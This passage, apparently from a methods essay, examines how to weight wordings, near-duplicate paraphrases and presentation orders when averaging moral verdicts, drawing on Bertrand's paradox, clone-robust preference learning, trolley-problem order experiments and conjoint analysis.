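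If there is a right weighting and the researcher knows nothing about it, equal weights also minimise the greatest possible total variation distance between her weights and the right ones. That greatest distance is 1 minus her smallest weight, reached when all the weight belongs on the wording she trusted least, and equal weights make the smallest weight as large as possible. The distance is at most 0.5 with two wordings but can reach 0.83 with six, in which case the averages could still differ by up to 83% of the gap between the highest and lowest shares. The guarantee is therefore weak for long lists, and it doesn't cover mistakes about which wordings should be on the list.

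### How many wordings are there?

The main objection to equal weights is that they depend on how one counts the wordings. Take the disease problem again. Suppose a researcher writes five paraphrases that describe the outcomes as lives saved and five that describe them as lives lost. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each paraphrase of a kind gets the same share as the original, so that 72% choose the certain programme under every lives-saved wording and 22% under every lives-lost wording. Equal weights give

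(5 × 72% + 5 × 22%) / 10 = 47%

which is a majority for the gamble. If she had written six of the first kind and four of the second, they would give

(6 × 72% + 4 × 22%) / 10 = 52%

which is a majority for the certain programme. Nobody's answer to any wording is different. The same thing happens if she keeps all ten of the original paraphrases and adds two more about lives saved, which raises the average to 51%.

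English has several ways to say that 200 people will be saved (they will survive, they will live, the programme will rescue them) and several ways to say that 400 will die. There is no standard inventory of these wordings from which a researcher could work out how many of each kind to include. If she starts from a sentence about saving lives and asks for rewordings that keep its meaning, she will probably get more sentences about saving lives.

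Statisticians and philosophers know this problem from other uses of the principle of indifference. It would be a mistake to divide the results of a die roll into "two" and "some other number" and give each a probability of one half, because the faces are alike and "some other number" covers five of them. With a die, we can use the physical faces to decide which possibilities count equally, but wordings have nothing comparable. Even in simple cases, it can be unclear where to stop listing possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin, which can land on heads or tails but also, very rarely, on its edge, so a list of the ways it could land should include the edge.

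The best-known version of the problem comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who published it in 1888. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* sets out three ways to apply the principle of indifference, each of which seems reasonable.

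| What one spreads evenly | When the chord is longer | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chord's angle, with one end fixed at a corner of the triangle | It passes inside the triangle's angle at that corner, which is a third of the possible angles | 1/3 |
| The point where the chord crosses a radius at right angles | It crosses the half of the radius nearest the centre | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint, anywhere inside the circle | The midpoint is in a smaller circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

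According to Shackel, the three methods in the table disagree because the principle can't be applied to an infinite set without a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets. A researcher can't give each chord the same probability and have the total come to 1, so she can only give equal probabilities to equally large sets of chords. The principle turns a measure into probabilities but doesn't supply one, and the three methods measure the chords differently.

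Philosophers disagree about what follows from Bertrand's paradox. Marinoff, in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, argues that Bertrand's question is vague and covers several different questions, each with a single answer once it is stated clearly. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that the question has one answer. He thought the answer shouldn't depend on the circle's size or position, because the question doesn't mention them, and this leads to one half. Shackel rejects both solutions and concludes that the paradox still refutes the general principle of indifference.

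A researcher who is averaging verdicts doesn't need to decide who is right. If Marinoff is right, "a random wording" is as vague as "a random chord", and she has to say how she would draw the wordings before the average means anything. If Shackel is right, the principle can't give her the weights. Jaynes's approach is the most promising for her, because she can look for changes that should make no difference to the average and choose weights that keep it the same under those changes. Adding a near-copy of a wording already on the list is plausibly one such change. Equal weights let a near-copy shift the average, and the similarity weights in the next section are an attempt to prevent that.

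Bertrand's problem concerns infinitely many chords, but it is also relevant to a finite list of paraphrases. The principle gives a definite answer for any finite list, but the researcher uses her ten sentences to represent all the ways of asking the question, and there is no limit to how many of those she could write.

### One weight for each type of wording

An obvious response is to sort the wordings into types and divide the weight equally between the types first. In the disease problem, lives-saved wordings would get half the weight between them, and lives-lost wordings the other half. Suppose there are T types and type t contains n_t wordings. Then each wording in type t has a weight of 1/(T · n_t), and the averaged verdict is

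V = (1/T) · Σ_t (average share within type t)

The result for the disease problem is now 47% whether the researcher writes five paraphrases of each type, six of one and four of the other, or ninety and ten. Extra paraphrases improve her estimate of the average for their type without increasing that type's weight. If the shares vary much more between types than within them, this is clearly better than giving each paraphrase equal weight.

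But she still has to choose the types. She could reasonably separate wordings in which somebody saves the 200 people from wordings in which the 200 simply survive, since someone who thinks that saving lives is different from letting people live might care whether there is a rescuer. There would then be three types, two of them with a share of 72%, and the average would be 55%. Or she could keep the lives-saved wordings together and separate "400 people will die" from "400 people will be lost", which would make the average 39%. She can therefore get 39%, 47% or 55% from the same answers by giving equal weights to types that a sensible person might draw up.

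The same issue arises with the three templates in MoralChoice, which Scherrer and colleagues weighted equally. But A/B and Repeat are both questions about what the model would do, while Compare is about what it prefers. If these count as two types of question, Compare should have half the weight. If a model chose an action 60% of the time under A/B, 60% under Repeat and 35% under Compare, its average would be 52% with equal weight per template and 47.5% with equal weight per question type.

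The choice of types can change the majority only if the shares fall on both sides of 50%, and even then some types may be less arbitrary than others. Each description in terms of lives saved has a counterpart in terms of lives lost, because if 200 of the 600 people will be saved, 400 will die. A researcher could include wordings only in such pairs, so the two kinds would always be equal in number. This rules out the list of six and four, and it gives her a reason, independent of how many sentences she happened to write, to treat saved and lost as the two types.

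The symmetry between saved and lost doesn't settle every case. A sentence that gives both outcomes ("200 people will be saved and 400 will die") is its own mirror image, and it seems a fair way to put the question. Suppose 55% chose the certain programme under this wording. If it counted as much as each of the other two wordings, the average would be just under 50%, a slim majority for the gamble. If it counted as much as the other two combined, the average would be 51%, a slim majority for the certain programme. Both calculations give the saved and lost wordings equal weight, so the symmetry gives no reason to prefer either calculation.

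## Correcting for near-duplicate wordings

If all wordings have equal weight, a researcher can change the average by adding a near-copy of one already on her list. One possible fix is to give a wording less weight the more it resembles the others, so that near-copies split a single weight.

### Copies in elections

Voting theorists met this problem with near-duplicate candidates. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer Ann to Bob and 40 prefer Bob to Ann, so Ann wins by 60 points to 40. Then Bill joins the race, and every voter ranks him just below Bob. Ann now gets two points from each of her 60 supporters, for a total of 120. Bob gets one point from each of those 60 voters and two from each of the other 40, for a total of 140. Bob now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about Ann and Bob.

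In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced a condition that rules this out, called independence of clones. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a group of candidates as clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a given outsider wins or whether the winner is one of the clones. The Borda count fails this test, and Procaccia and colleagues show that a standard way of training language models on human preferences fails it too.

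### Why copies shift learned preferences

In this kind of training, annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. An algorithm then turns their choices into a reward function, r, which gives each answer a score. The standard algorithm assumes that the chance of choosing answer x over answer y depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(x beats y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

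It estimates the scores by maximum likelihood, with a small penalty on large scores, and fits one set of scores to all annotators, even if they disagree.

An answer's average win rate is the proportion of annotators who choose it over another answer, averaged over all the answers in the set (an answer scores 50% against itself). Procaccia and colleagues show that the fitted scores satisfy this equation for every x, where c is a positive constant that depends on the penalty:

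observed average win rate of x = c · r(x) + average win rate of x predicted by the scores

Both terms on the right increase with r(x), so the algorithm ranks answers by average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues noticed this in 2023. The average win rate is close to a Borda count, because an answer gains from every rival it beats, and a copied rival counts twice.

Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which 40% of annotators rank three answers a, b, c; 30% rank them c, a, b; and 30% rank them b, c, a.

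| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average | Average after copying c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Answer b usually beats c, while a narrowly loses to c, so adding a second copy of c helps b and hurts a. The algorithm's top-ranked answer changes from a to b, although no annotator has changed their opinion.

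### Weights from Voronoi cells

Exact copies can be merged, but near-copies differ by a synonym or a small change in grammar, and there is no obvious point at which to stop merging them. Procaccia and colleagues instead place the answers in a space using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. An answer's Voronoi cell is the part of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the set. Each answer's weight is its cell's share of the total volume, so answers crowded together get small weights.

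Their algorithm, weighted maximum likelihood, multiplies each comparison by the weights of the two answers involved. It then ranks answers by a weighted average win rate:

Σ_y w(y) · P(x beats y)

If a, b and c had equal cells in the example above, each would have a weight of one third. Adding an exact copy of c would split c's third between the two, so the averages would stay at 53%, 50% and 47%.

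The algorithm is provably robust to approximate clones. For any tolerance, however small, there is a distance such that adding one answer within that distance of an existing answer changes no score by more than the tolerance. The new answer's score also differs from that existing answer's score by no more than the tolerance. How close the new answer must be depends on the answers already in the set.

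The proof assumes that the observed win rates match the true ones, which is roughly true if each pair is compared many times. It also assumes that preferences are smooth, meaning that for every annotator, the true rewards of two answers differ by at most K times the distance between the answers, where K is a fixed number. Without this assumption, people could love one answer and hate its nearest neighbour, so the neighbour would not be a copy in any useful sense.

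Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote answers focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated three types of annotators with different tastes. The standard algorithm gave romance the highest reward, but when the researchers added answers about restaurants that nearly copied the food answers, art came out on top. The weighted algorithm's rewards hardly changed. The test was favourable to the method because the annotators' tastes formed the same kind of cycle as in the three-answer example, and the researchers say it does not show how often clones cause trouble in practice.

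### From answers to wordings

The theorem is about answers that annotators compare, so using the weights for framings of a question is an inference. The algebra supports it, because the weighted average win rate is the same kind of sum as the averaged verdict V(w), with rival answers in place of framings. But the smoothness assumption now has to be that wordings close together in the space get similar verdict shares.

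Suppose that holds, and the gap between two wordings' shares is at most K times the distance between them. If someone adds a copy at distance d from its original, the earlier bound for two weightings gives

|V′ − V| ≤ (weight taken from wordings other than the original) × (max p − min p) + (copy's weight) × K × d

Here V and V′ are the averages before and after, and both terms are small if the copy is close.

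Suppose wordings of the disease problem lie on a line from 0 to 1. The lives-saved wording is at 0.20, with 72% choosing the certain programme, and the lives-lost wording is at 0.80, with 22%. The boundary between their cells is at 0.50, so each gets half the weight and the average is 47%. Now add a near-copy of the lives-saved wording at 0.22, also with 72%. The boundaries move to 0.21 and 0.51, and the weights become 21%, 30% and 49%. The average is now 47.5%, so the majority still favours the gamble, whereas equal weights would give 55%. Any number of further copies between 0.20 and 0.22 would leave the average at 47.5%.

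This also answers how much weight a sentence stating both outcomes should have. If it sits at 0.50 on the line and has a share of 55%, the three weights are 35%, 30% and 35%, and the average is 49.4%. If the two original wordings were at 0.10 and 0.90 instead, the middle sentence would have a weight of 40% and the average would be 50.2%, so the researcher's placement of the wordings would have changed the majority.

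The weights also depend on where the line ends. With only the two original wordings, extending the line from 0 to −0.2, to make room for more extreme lives-saved wordings, gives the lives-saved wording 58% of the weight and an average of 51%. Extending it to 1.2 instead gives an average of 43%. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise Voronoi weights for depending heavily on an arbitrary choice of space. Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in the embedding space for the Paris example and found similar results with other choices, but that is only one prompt. Nobody knows where the space of possible wordings ends, and measuring its volume brings back the difficulty in Bertrand's paradox.

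### What counts as close

The method needs a distance that reflects how wordings affect verdicts, and textual similarity can be a poor guide to that. In the negation audit by Elkins and Chun, changing "should" to "should not" took the small models' endorsement from 24% to 77%. A distance that counted shared words would treat the two proposals as near-copies. They could still satisfy the smoothness condition with a large enough K, but the guarantee would then cover only nearly identical copies.

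The opposite error is to treat wordings as distinct when they have the same effect. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) measured how much larger an effect a new framing can have than a paraphrase. They gave five language models instructions that assigned two opposed roles, such as a strict Kantian, who judges acts by duty, and a utilitarian, who judges them by total well-being. They framed the instruction in three ways: as one person who is both things, as two roles held at the same time, and as a description of both sets of traits without the role names. They also wrote three paraphrases of the first framing that changed only the connecting phrase, for example "at once" instead of "both".

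A separate model then sorted the responses by whether they took one side, blended the two, presented each in turn or refused. Lee and colleagues compared the mix of these forms under different instructions by total variation distance, which is 1 when two mixes have nothing in common. The distance averaged 0.283 between the three framings and 0.032 between the four wordings of the first framing. In individual models, it ranged from 0.244 to 0.339 between framings and from 0.023 to 0.075 between wordings.

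Pooling all six instructions with equal weights would give the first framing two thirds of the weight, although its four versions are almost interchangeable. Grouping those versions would reduce this to one third. This is a good reason to group wordings before weighting them, at least for questions like these.

The evidence for moral questions is weaker. For the Kantian and the utilitarian, who answered questions based on moral dilemmas, the distance between framings was 0.123. This was larger than the distance between paraphrases but the smallest of the eight pairs of roles; for an introvert and an extravert it was 0.609. Swapping the order of the two moral roles changed the mix of forms by 0.097, almost as much as reframing did, so grouping by framing alone would leave out a difference of similar size. These distances also compare the form of responses, not their verdicts. Across the whole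 study, the average leaning towards one role or the other changed much less between framings than the form did.

Evidence about people's moral judgments is consistent with grouping similar wordings, but it comes from separate experiments. Changing the adjective made little difference in the study by O'Hara and colleagues, whereas describing outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved shifted choices in the disease problem by 50 percentage points. To justify a measure of distance between wordings, a researcher would have to collect answers to many wordings of the same cases and check that close wordings get similar shares of each answer. She could then use the measure on new cases, provided they follow the same pattern.

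A researcher shouldn't define the closeness of two wordings by their verdict shares on the case she is averaging, because wordings that agree would then count as copies. A single dissenting wording could have as much weight as a group of nine different wordings that agree.

### Other ways to discount copies

Voronoi weights can also treat near-copies very unequally. On the line from 0 to 1, the lives-saved wording at 0.20 and an exact copy of it would each get 25% of the weight. If the copy moved to 0.201, the original would get about 20% and the copy about 30%. Their combined weight barely changes, so this matters only if the two wordings have different verdict shares, as they might when each has few answers.

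Berriaud and Wattenhofer avoid the jump by drawing a ball of fixed radius around each item. Every point inside at least one ball carries the same weight, which is split equally among the items within that radius of it. Near-copies share almost all of their points and so get almost the same weight, and the method needs no outer boundary. Their proof that the rule treats symmetrical items equally and changes smoothly relies on ordinary straight-line distance.

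In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) later extend the idea to any distance. They link all items within some threshold of each other, and put items with exactly the same neighbours, counting themselves, in one class. They give each class an equal share of the weight, split equally among its members, and then average the weights over all thresholds up to a maximum. At each threshold, this gives every type of wording equal weight, with the distance determining the types.

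For the line with wordings at 0.20, 0.22 and 0.80, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Lives saved (0.20) | Near-copy (0.22) | Lives lost (0.80) | Averaged verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 55.3% |
| Voronoi cells, line from 0 to 1 | 21% | 30% | 49% | 47.5% |
| Balls of radius 0.1 | 26% | 26% | 48% | 48.2% |
| Thresholds up to 0.2, counted equally | 26% | 26% | 48% | 47.8% |

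All three corrections keep the majority for the gamble, but the weights depend on the chosen radius. With a radius of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the balls around the two near-copies overlap less, the near-copies together get 60% of the weight, and the average is 52%. With a radius of 0.01 or less, the balls don't overlap and the weights are equal again. The maximum threshold has a similar effect in the last rule.

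In the table, a cluster's total weight rises slightly when a copy joins it, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this cannot always be avoided. Suppose three near-copies are far from a fourth item. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, keeping each group's total fixed gives one eighth to each item in the pair and one quarter to the third. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry requires one sixth each. As the three get closer together, the two arrangements become nearly identical, but their weights still differ. A rule therefore can't keep every cluster's total fixed while also treating symmetrical items equally and near-copies almost equally. Berriaud and Wattenhofer drop the fixed totals and require only that adding a copy has almost no effect on items further away.

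Berriaud and colleagues prove that the total weight of a set of near-copies has a limit that depends on how spread out they are, not on how many there are. They apply this to social media, where a campaign may post many versions of one message. In a simulated feed of 26 posts, they added 20 variants of one post. With equal weights, the campaign received close to half of the total weight, and with the correction it received about as much as a few independent posts. But the correction also reduced the weight of six similar posts by independent users, because the distance between posts did not indicate who had coordinated.

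If eight of ten people independently describe the disease problem in terms of lives saved, a correction for near-duplicates treats their descriptions much like eight paraphrases by one researcher. An odd wording that nobody would use can then get nearly as much weight as all eight combined, because it resembles nothing else on the list. To make the average reflect the questions people actually encounter, a researcher has to count how often each wording occurs, and these corrections remove that information.

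## Averaging over the order of presentation

A fixed set of n cases can be presented in n! orders (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), so three cases have 6 orders and five have 120. Researchers who agree on the cases therefore agree on the complete list of orders, and none of them can shift the average by thinking of another. They can still shift it by thinking of another wording, because nobody can list every wording of a question.

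### The symmetry argument

A relabelling shuffles the names A, B, C and so on among the cases. For example, swapping A and B turns the order ABC into BAC and the order CAB into CBA. If a researcher thinks nothing about the cases is a reason to favour one order over another, her weights should stay the same under every relabelling, and only equal weights do.

To see why, take any two orders, s and t. One relabelling turns s into t, because it replaces the first case in s with the first case in t, the second with the second, and so on. If relabelling never changes a weight, s and t must have the same weight. This holds for every pair of orders, and the n! weights add up to 1, so

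w_s = 1/n! for every order s

The same algebra would give ten paraphrases a weight of one tenth each if the researcher required the weights to stay the same however she shuffled them. But she would be shuffling only the ten sentences she happened to write. Relabelling can turn any one order into each of the others, whereas no similar operation turns one description of a trolley problem into every other description. Swapping lives saved for lives lost comes closest, though it only connects descriptions in pairs.

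Many designs vary both order and wording. In the MoralChoice survey, symmetry between the two actions supports giving each order half the weight, but it doesn't support giving each of the three templates a weight of one third.

The argument needs more than the assumption that order is morally irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, assume that few people think one ought to judge case A worse than case B when A comes first but not when B does. If so, the right verdict is the same in every order. But people's answers could be closer to that verdict in some orders than in others, and a researcher who knew which ones would have a reason to give them more weight.

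### Two orders out of 120

Wiegmann and colleagues ran their own experiment to test how much order could change verdicts. In each case, a runaway train is heading for three workers, and Karl, who works in the control centre, can save them only by doing something that kills one other person. In Switch he diverts the train onto a side track, and in Footbridge he pushes a heavy person in front of it. Three other cases, Trap, Redirect and Run Over, fall between these two. In Trap, he opens a trapdoor to drop the person onto the track.

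Fifty participants judged all five cases. Half saw them in order from Switch to Footbridge, and the other half saw them in reverse. All of them rated from 1 to 6 whether Karl should act. In the table, a rating of 3 or less counts as a verdict against acting. The last column comes from a pilot study in which 100 other students judged one case each.

| Case | Against acting, Switch first | Against acting, Footbridge first | Equal weights | Tipping weight on the Footbridge-first order | Against acting, case judged alone |
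| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 32% | 68% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Run Over | 32% | 72% | 52% | 45% | 10% |
| Redirect | 40% | 72% | 56% | 31% | 30% |
| Trap | 52% | 80% | 66% | none | 40% |
| Footbridge | 76% | 80% | 78% | none | 80% |

With equal weights, Switch is an exact tie, so giving either order slightly more weight produces a majority. A majority opposes acting in Run Over, but it would disappear if the weight of the Footbridge-first order fell to 44%. In Trap and Footbridge, a majority opposes acting whichever order is used, so no weighting of the orders can change the verdict.

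The figures for Switch come from the paper's table, which gives 68%. The paper's text twice gives 18 of 25 people on each side, or 72%, but its count of individual answers has 17, which matches the table. The average is 50% either way.

Demaree-Cotton points out that 25 people per order is the smallest sample in any of the studies she compared. The usual approximation gives each average a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the majorities in Switch, Run Over and Redirect are all uncertain. She also wonders whether participants considered more than morality when asked "Should Karl perform the proposed action?", although the initial instructions told them to answer in terms of morality.

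A larger sample would not help with the 118 orders that nobody tried. Suppose that 68% of people oppose diverting the train in Switch if an earlier case has influenced them and 32% do otherwise. At least three accounts of this influence fit the two shares:

| What influences verdicts on Switch | Share of the 120 orders | Average against acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only Footbridge, and only if it opens the sequence | 20% | 39% |
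| Only Footbridge, anywhere before Switch | 50% | 50% |
| Any case before Switch | 80% | 61% |

The average over all 120 orders could therefore fall on either side of 50%, and the equal-weight average of the two tested orders doesn't show which. Wiegmann and colleagues chose these orders because they expected a strong effect, reasoning that people would be more likely to carry a verdict from one case to the next if neighbouring cases differed only a little. They also review an earlier experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, in which people judged only Switch and Footbridge. In that experiment, 94% found diverting the trolley acceptable when Switch came first and 78% when it came second. Two cases have only two possible orders, so the experiment covered them all.

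### Counterbalancing

Experimenters usually deal with order by counterbalancing, which means giving different participants different orders so that no case always has the same advantage. If each chosen order gets the same number of people, those orders have equal weights and the others have none. Testing all 120 orders of five cases with 25 people per order would take 3,000 people. With a language model it would take 3,000 conversations, which is much more practical. But testing every order of a long list is impossible even with a model. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) used 32 moral scenarios, which have about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders, so they presented them in two blocks of 16 and varied the order within and between blocks.

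The simplest counterbalancing uses one order and its reverse, as the trolley experiment did. For any two cases, this puts each one earlier half the time. But Switch always came first or last, and Redirect always came third.

A Latin square balances positions instead. It is a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column. With rows as orders and columns as positions, five cases need only five orders:

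ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC, EABCD

Each case now appears once in every position. But A comes directly before B in four of the five orders, compared with one in five of all 120 possible orders. If A is Footbridge and B is Switch, the square has mostly replaced the effect of a case's position with the effect of reading Footbridge just before Switch.

Ten orders are enough to balance which case follows which as well. The first five are ABECD and the four orders made by repeatedly moving every letter one step along the alphabet, with E going back to A. The other five are the reverses of these. Across the ten orders, every case comes directly after every other case exactly twice.

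| Scheme for five cases | Orders | Balances each case's position | Balances which of two cases comes earlier | Balances which case comes directly before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One order and its reverse | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Latin square above | 5 | yes | no | no |
| Ten orders built from ABECD | 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| All orders | 120 | yes | yes | yes |

A partial scheme gives the same average as all 120 orders if verdicts depend only on something the scheme balances. For example, the Latin square is enough, apart from sampling error, if the verdict on a case depends only on the case's position. None of the smaller schemes is enough if the verdict depends on the whole sequence of earlier cases, as it might when people carry a principle from one case to the next.

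A researcher can avoid guessing which features matter by drawing a random order for each participant. Every order then has the same chance of appearing, so her estimate, averaged over repeated draws, equals the uniform average, even if she uses only 200 of 10^35 orders. This works because there is a complete list of orders to draw from, whereas she can only draw wordings at random from the sentences that somebody has written.

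### Whether the first verdict should count for more

The symmetry argument assumes that a single weighting of orders applies to every case. But a researcher can treat all the cases alike and still use a different weighting for each, for instance by judging every case only on the answers of people who saw it first. Symmetry then requires equal weights only for orders that put the case being judged in the same position. If that case is Switch, relabelling the other cases can turn any order with Switch third into any other such order, but it can't move Switch from third to second. The 120 weights therefore reduce to five, one for each position, and symmetry doesn't fix those five.

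Wiegmann and colleagues treat the verdict on a case judged alone as the baseline and count any departure from it as an order effect. A majority favors acting in four of their five cases if all the weight goes on that baseline, but in none if the two orders are weighted equally.

The best reason to favour the first verdict is that order effects tend to run in one direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman observe in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist* that order typically influences one case in a matched pair more than the other. In the trolley experiment, 20 of the 25 people who started with Footbridge opposed the push, and only three of those 20 switched to approving later in the sequence. Of the 17 who started by approving in Switch, 11 had changed to opposing the action by the time they reached Footbridge, as one would expect from the verdicts on the cases judged alone. If starting with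 Footbridge distorts later verdicts and starting with Switch doesn't, averaging the two orders equally only halves the distortion.

But the order effect may not be a distortion. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. Someone who forbids the push might justify her verdict by the principle that one must not kill an innocent person, then apply that principle to the other cases, which all involve killing one. We can't tell from the data whether this happened. If it did, her verdict on Switch results from reasoning that a person who saw Switch first was not prompted to do.

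Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, similarly distinguish genuine ordering effects, where the same information leads to different judgments because it came in a different sequence, from updating effects, where considering one case changes how someone judges the next. They hold that an updating effect is not in itself a reason to think a judgment unreliable, and that treating earlier cases as irrelevant is too hasty. They think the evidence for genuine ordering effects is weak, and add that distrusting every judgment sensitive to order in this sense would also mean distrusting deliberation, testimony, memory and perception.

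On this view, someone who judges Switch last has considered four more cases than someone who judges it first, so the later verdict could be better. That is a reason to give later positions more weight, while the argument from one-sided influence is a reason to give them less. A researcher who does either is relying on a theory of what happens when people compare cases, and can no longer justify the weights by symmetry.

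The single-case baseline is also less steady than it looks. Of the people who saw Switch first in the main experiment, 32% opposed acting, compared with 15% of those who saw it alone, though neither group had judged another case beforehand. The groups had only 25 and 20 people, so the gap could be due to chance. The settings also differed, since one group answered on computers in a laboratory and researchers approached the other on campus.

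For some verdicts, using only first answers is impossible. In Haidt and Baron's *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (1996), a man selling a 1984 Mazda knows that a third of that year's cars break down at 50,000 miles, and he lies to the buyer about which year had the defect. Participants rated how immoral this was in three versions, with the buyer as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. According to Demaree-Cotton, 88% rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger when the stranger came first, compared with 66% when the friend came first.

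To make this comparison, a person has to rate both versions, one before the other. Weighting the two orders equally is most natural here and gives an average of 77%. Any other weighting gives between 66% and 88%, which is still a majority. But three versions can be presented in six orders, and the experiment used only two, both with the acquaintance in the middle.

The order mattered more when Haidt and Baron asked about harmful acts and omissions. In one of their experiments, 66% of participants rated the act as worse than the omission when the omission came first, but only 39% did when the act came first. Weighting the two orders equally gives 52.5%, and this majority disappears if the omission-first order gets less than about 41% of the weight.

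### Which cases, and in what sequences

Symmetry among orders applies only once someone has chosen the cases, and reordering those cases can't reveal the effect of a case that the study leaves out. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, describes an effect that Liao and colleagues found with a case called Loop. In Loop, a button diverts the trolley onto a side track that curves back towards the five, and only a bystander on that track stops it from killing them. People are less willing to permit pressing the button after judging a case in which a button moves a bystander into the trolley's path than after judging Switch. Demaree-Cotton reports that 56% denied it was permissible after the first case and 34% after Switch.

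Adding near-duplicate cases can shift the average even when researchers include every order and weight them all equally. Suppose that opposition to diverting the train in Switch is 32%, but rises to 68% when Footbridge comes anywhere before it. Footbridge comes before Switch in half of all orders, so the average is 50%. If the researcher adds a second case with the same effect, at least one of the two comes before Switch in two thirds of the orders, and the average rises to 56%. With nine such cases, it would be 64%.

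Outside experiments, people don't come across cases in random order, and often they come across only one. Wiegmann and colleagues recount that most of the philosopher Alastair Norcross's students say that diverting the trolley is permissible when he asks about it first, but considerably fewer do when he has just asked about killing a healthy person for organs that would save five others. Wiegmann and colleagues think that similar effects could arise in opinion polls that ask about several moral issues in a row. If a poll always asks its questions in the same order, the average over all orders estimates how people would answer a shuffled poll, which may differ from how they answer the real one.

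## Weights from how often each wording is used

An average over paraphrases that a researcher invented, like an average over shuffled polls, may not predict how people answer the questions they meet in ordinary life. If the aim is to predict those answers, the obvious weight for a wording is the share of encounters with the case in which people use or meet that wording. V(w) is then the probability that a typical encounter ends in the stated verdict.

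Weighting wordings by how often they are used requires a target population, which is all the wordings that people would use or meet in the setting the verdict is about. Suppose a health official wants to know how newspaper readers will react to the choice in the disease problem, and nine reports in ten describe the outcomes as deaths. The lives-saved wording then gets a weight of 10%, and the share choosing the certain programme is 0.1 × 72% + 0.9 × 22%, or 27%. The tipping weight on the lives-saved wording is 56%, so a rough survey of reports is enough to show whether the actual weight is above or below that.

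Frequency weights also avoid the problem of deciding what counts as one wording. If the lives-saved wording makes up 40% of use and turns out to come in two versions, with 30% and 10%, treating them separately does not change the average, provided each version is weighted by its own measured share. Equal weights would have counted the lives-saved wording twice after the split.

She still has to decide whether to count speakers or listeners. Suppose nine people each tell one friend that 200 will be saved, while one newspaper tells 91 readers that 400 will die. If she counts speakers, the lives-saved wording gets 90% of the weight and the average is 67%. If she counts listeners, it gets 9% and the average is 26.5%. Counting listeners is the right choice for predicting what listeners will think.

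### The same problem in conjoint experiments

Political scientists have worked on a closely related problem. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two profiles, such as those of candidates for office. A computer randomly picks each candidate's attributes, such as party, gender, age and policies, so the researcher can estimate the effect of each one separately.

The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define it as an expectation, which one can write as a sum:

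AMCE = Σ_a π(a) · [Y(ℓ, a) − Y(ℓ₀, a)]

Here ℓ is the level of interest of one attribute, such as "woman", and ℓ₀ is the comparison level, such as "man". Each a is a combination of all the other attributes, and π(a) is the probability of that combination. Y(ℓ, a) is the probability that a respondent chooses a profile with level ℓ and combination a. The AMCE is a weighted average like V(w), but it averages differences between shares, and it does so over combinations of attributes instead of framings.

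The weights matter here for the same reason. Suppose that being a woman gains a candidate 6 points if she wants to cut the military budget and costs her 6 points if she wants a strong defence. If half the profiles take each position, the AMCE is zero. If 90% of the profiles want cuts, the AMCE is 4.8 points.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint studies published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. They found that 88% gave all levels of each attribute the same probability, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice of distribution. They propose using the distribution in a target population of profiles instead, which gives what they call the population AMCE. This differs from the uniform version only if the two distributions differ and the attribute's effect depends on the other attributes.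 Similarly, reweighting wordings changes the average verdict only if the verdict share differs between wordings.

De la Cuesta and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates described by 13 attributes. Because the attribute values were drawn independently and uniformly, two thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights. Of the 296 Republican legislators they could classify, one was in favour and two were neutral. They therefore used the characteristics of members of the 115th Congress, separately for each party, as their target for every attribute except personality.

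The table gives the effect of being a woman on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Distribution of the other attributes | Candidates for Congress | All candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, as in the original experiment | −0.09 (−1.71 to 1.48) | −1.25 (−2.36 to −0.19) |
| Republican legislators | −1.98 (−3.54 to −0.42) | −2.20 (−3.30 to −1.10) |
| Democratic legislators | +5.69 (4.13 to 7.25) | +2.64 (1.53 to 3.74) |

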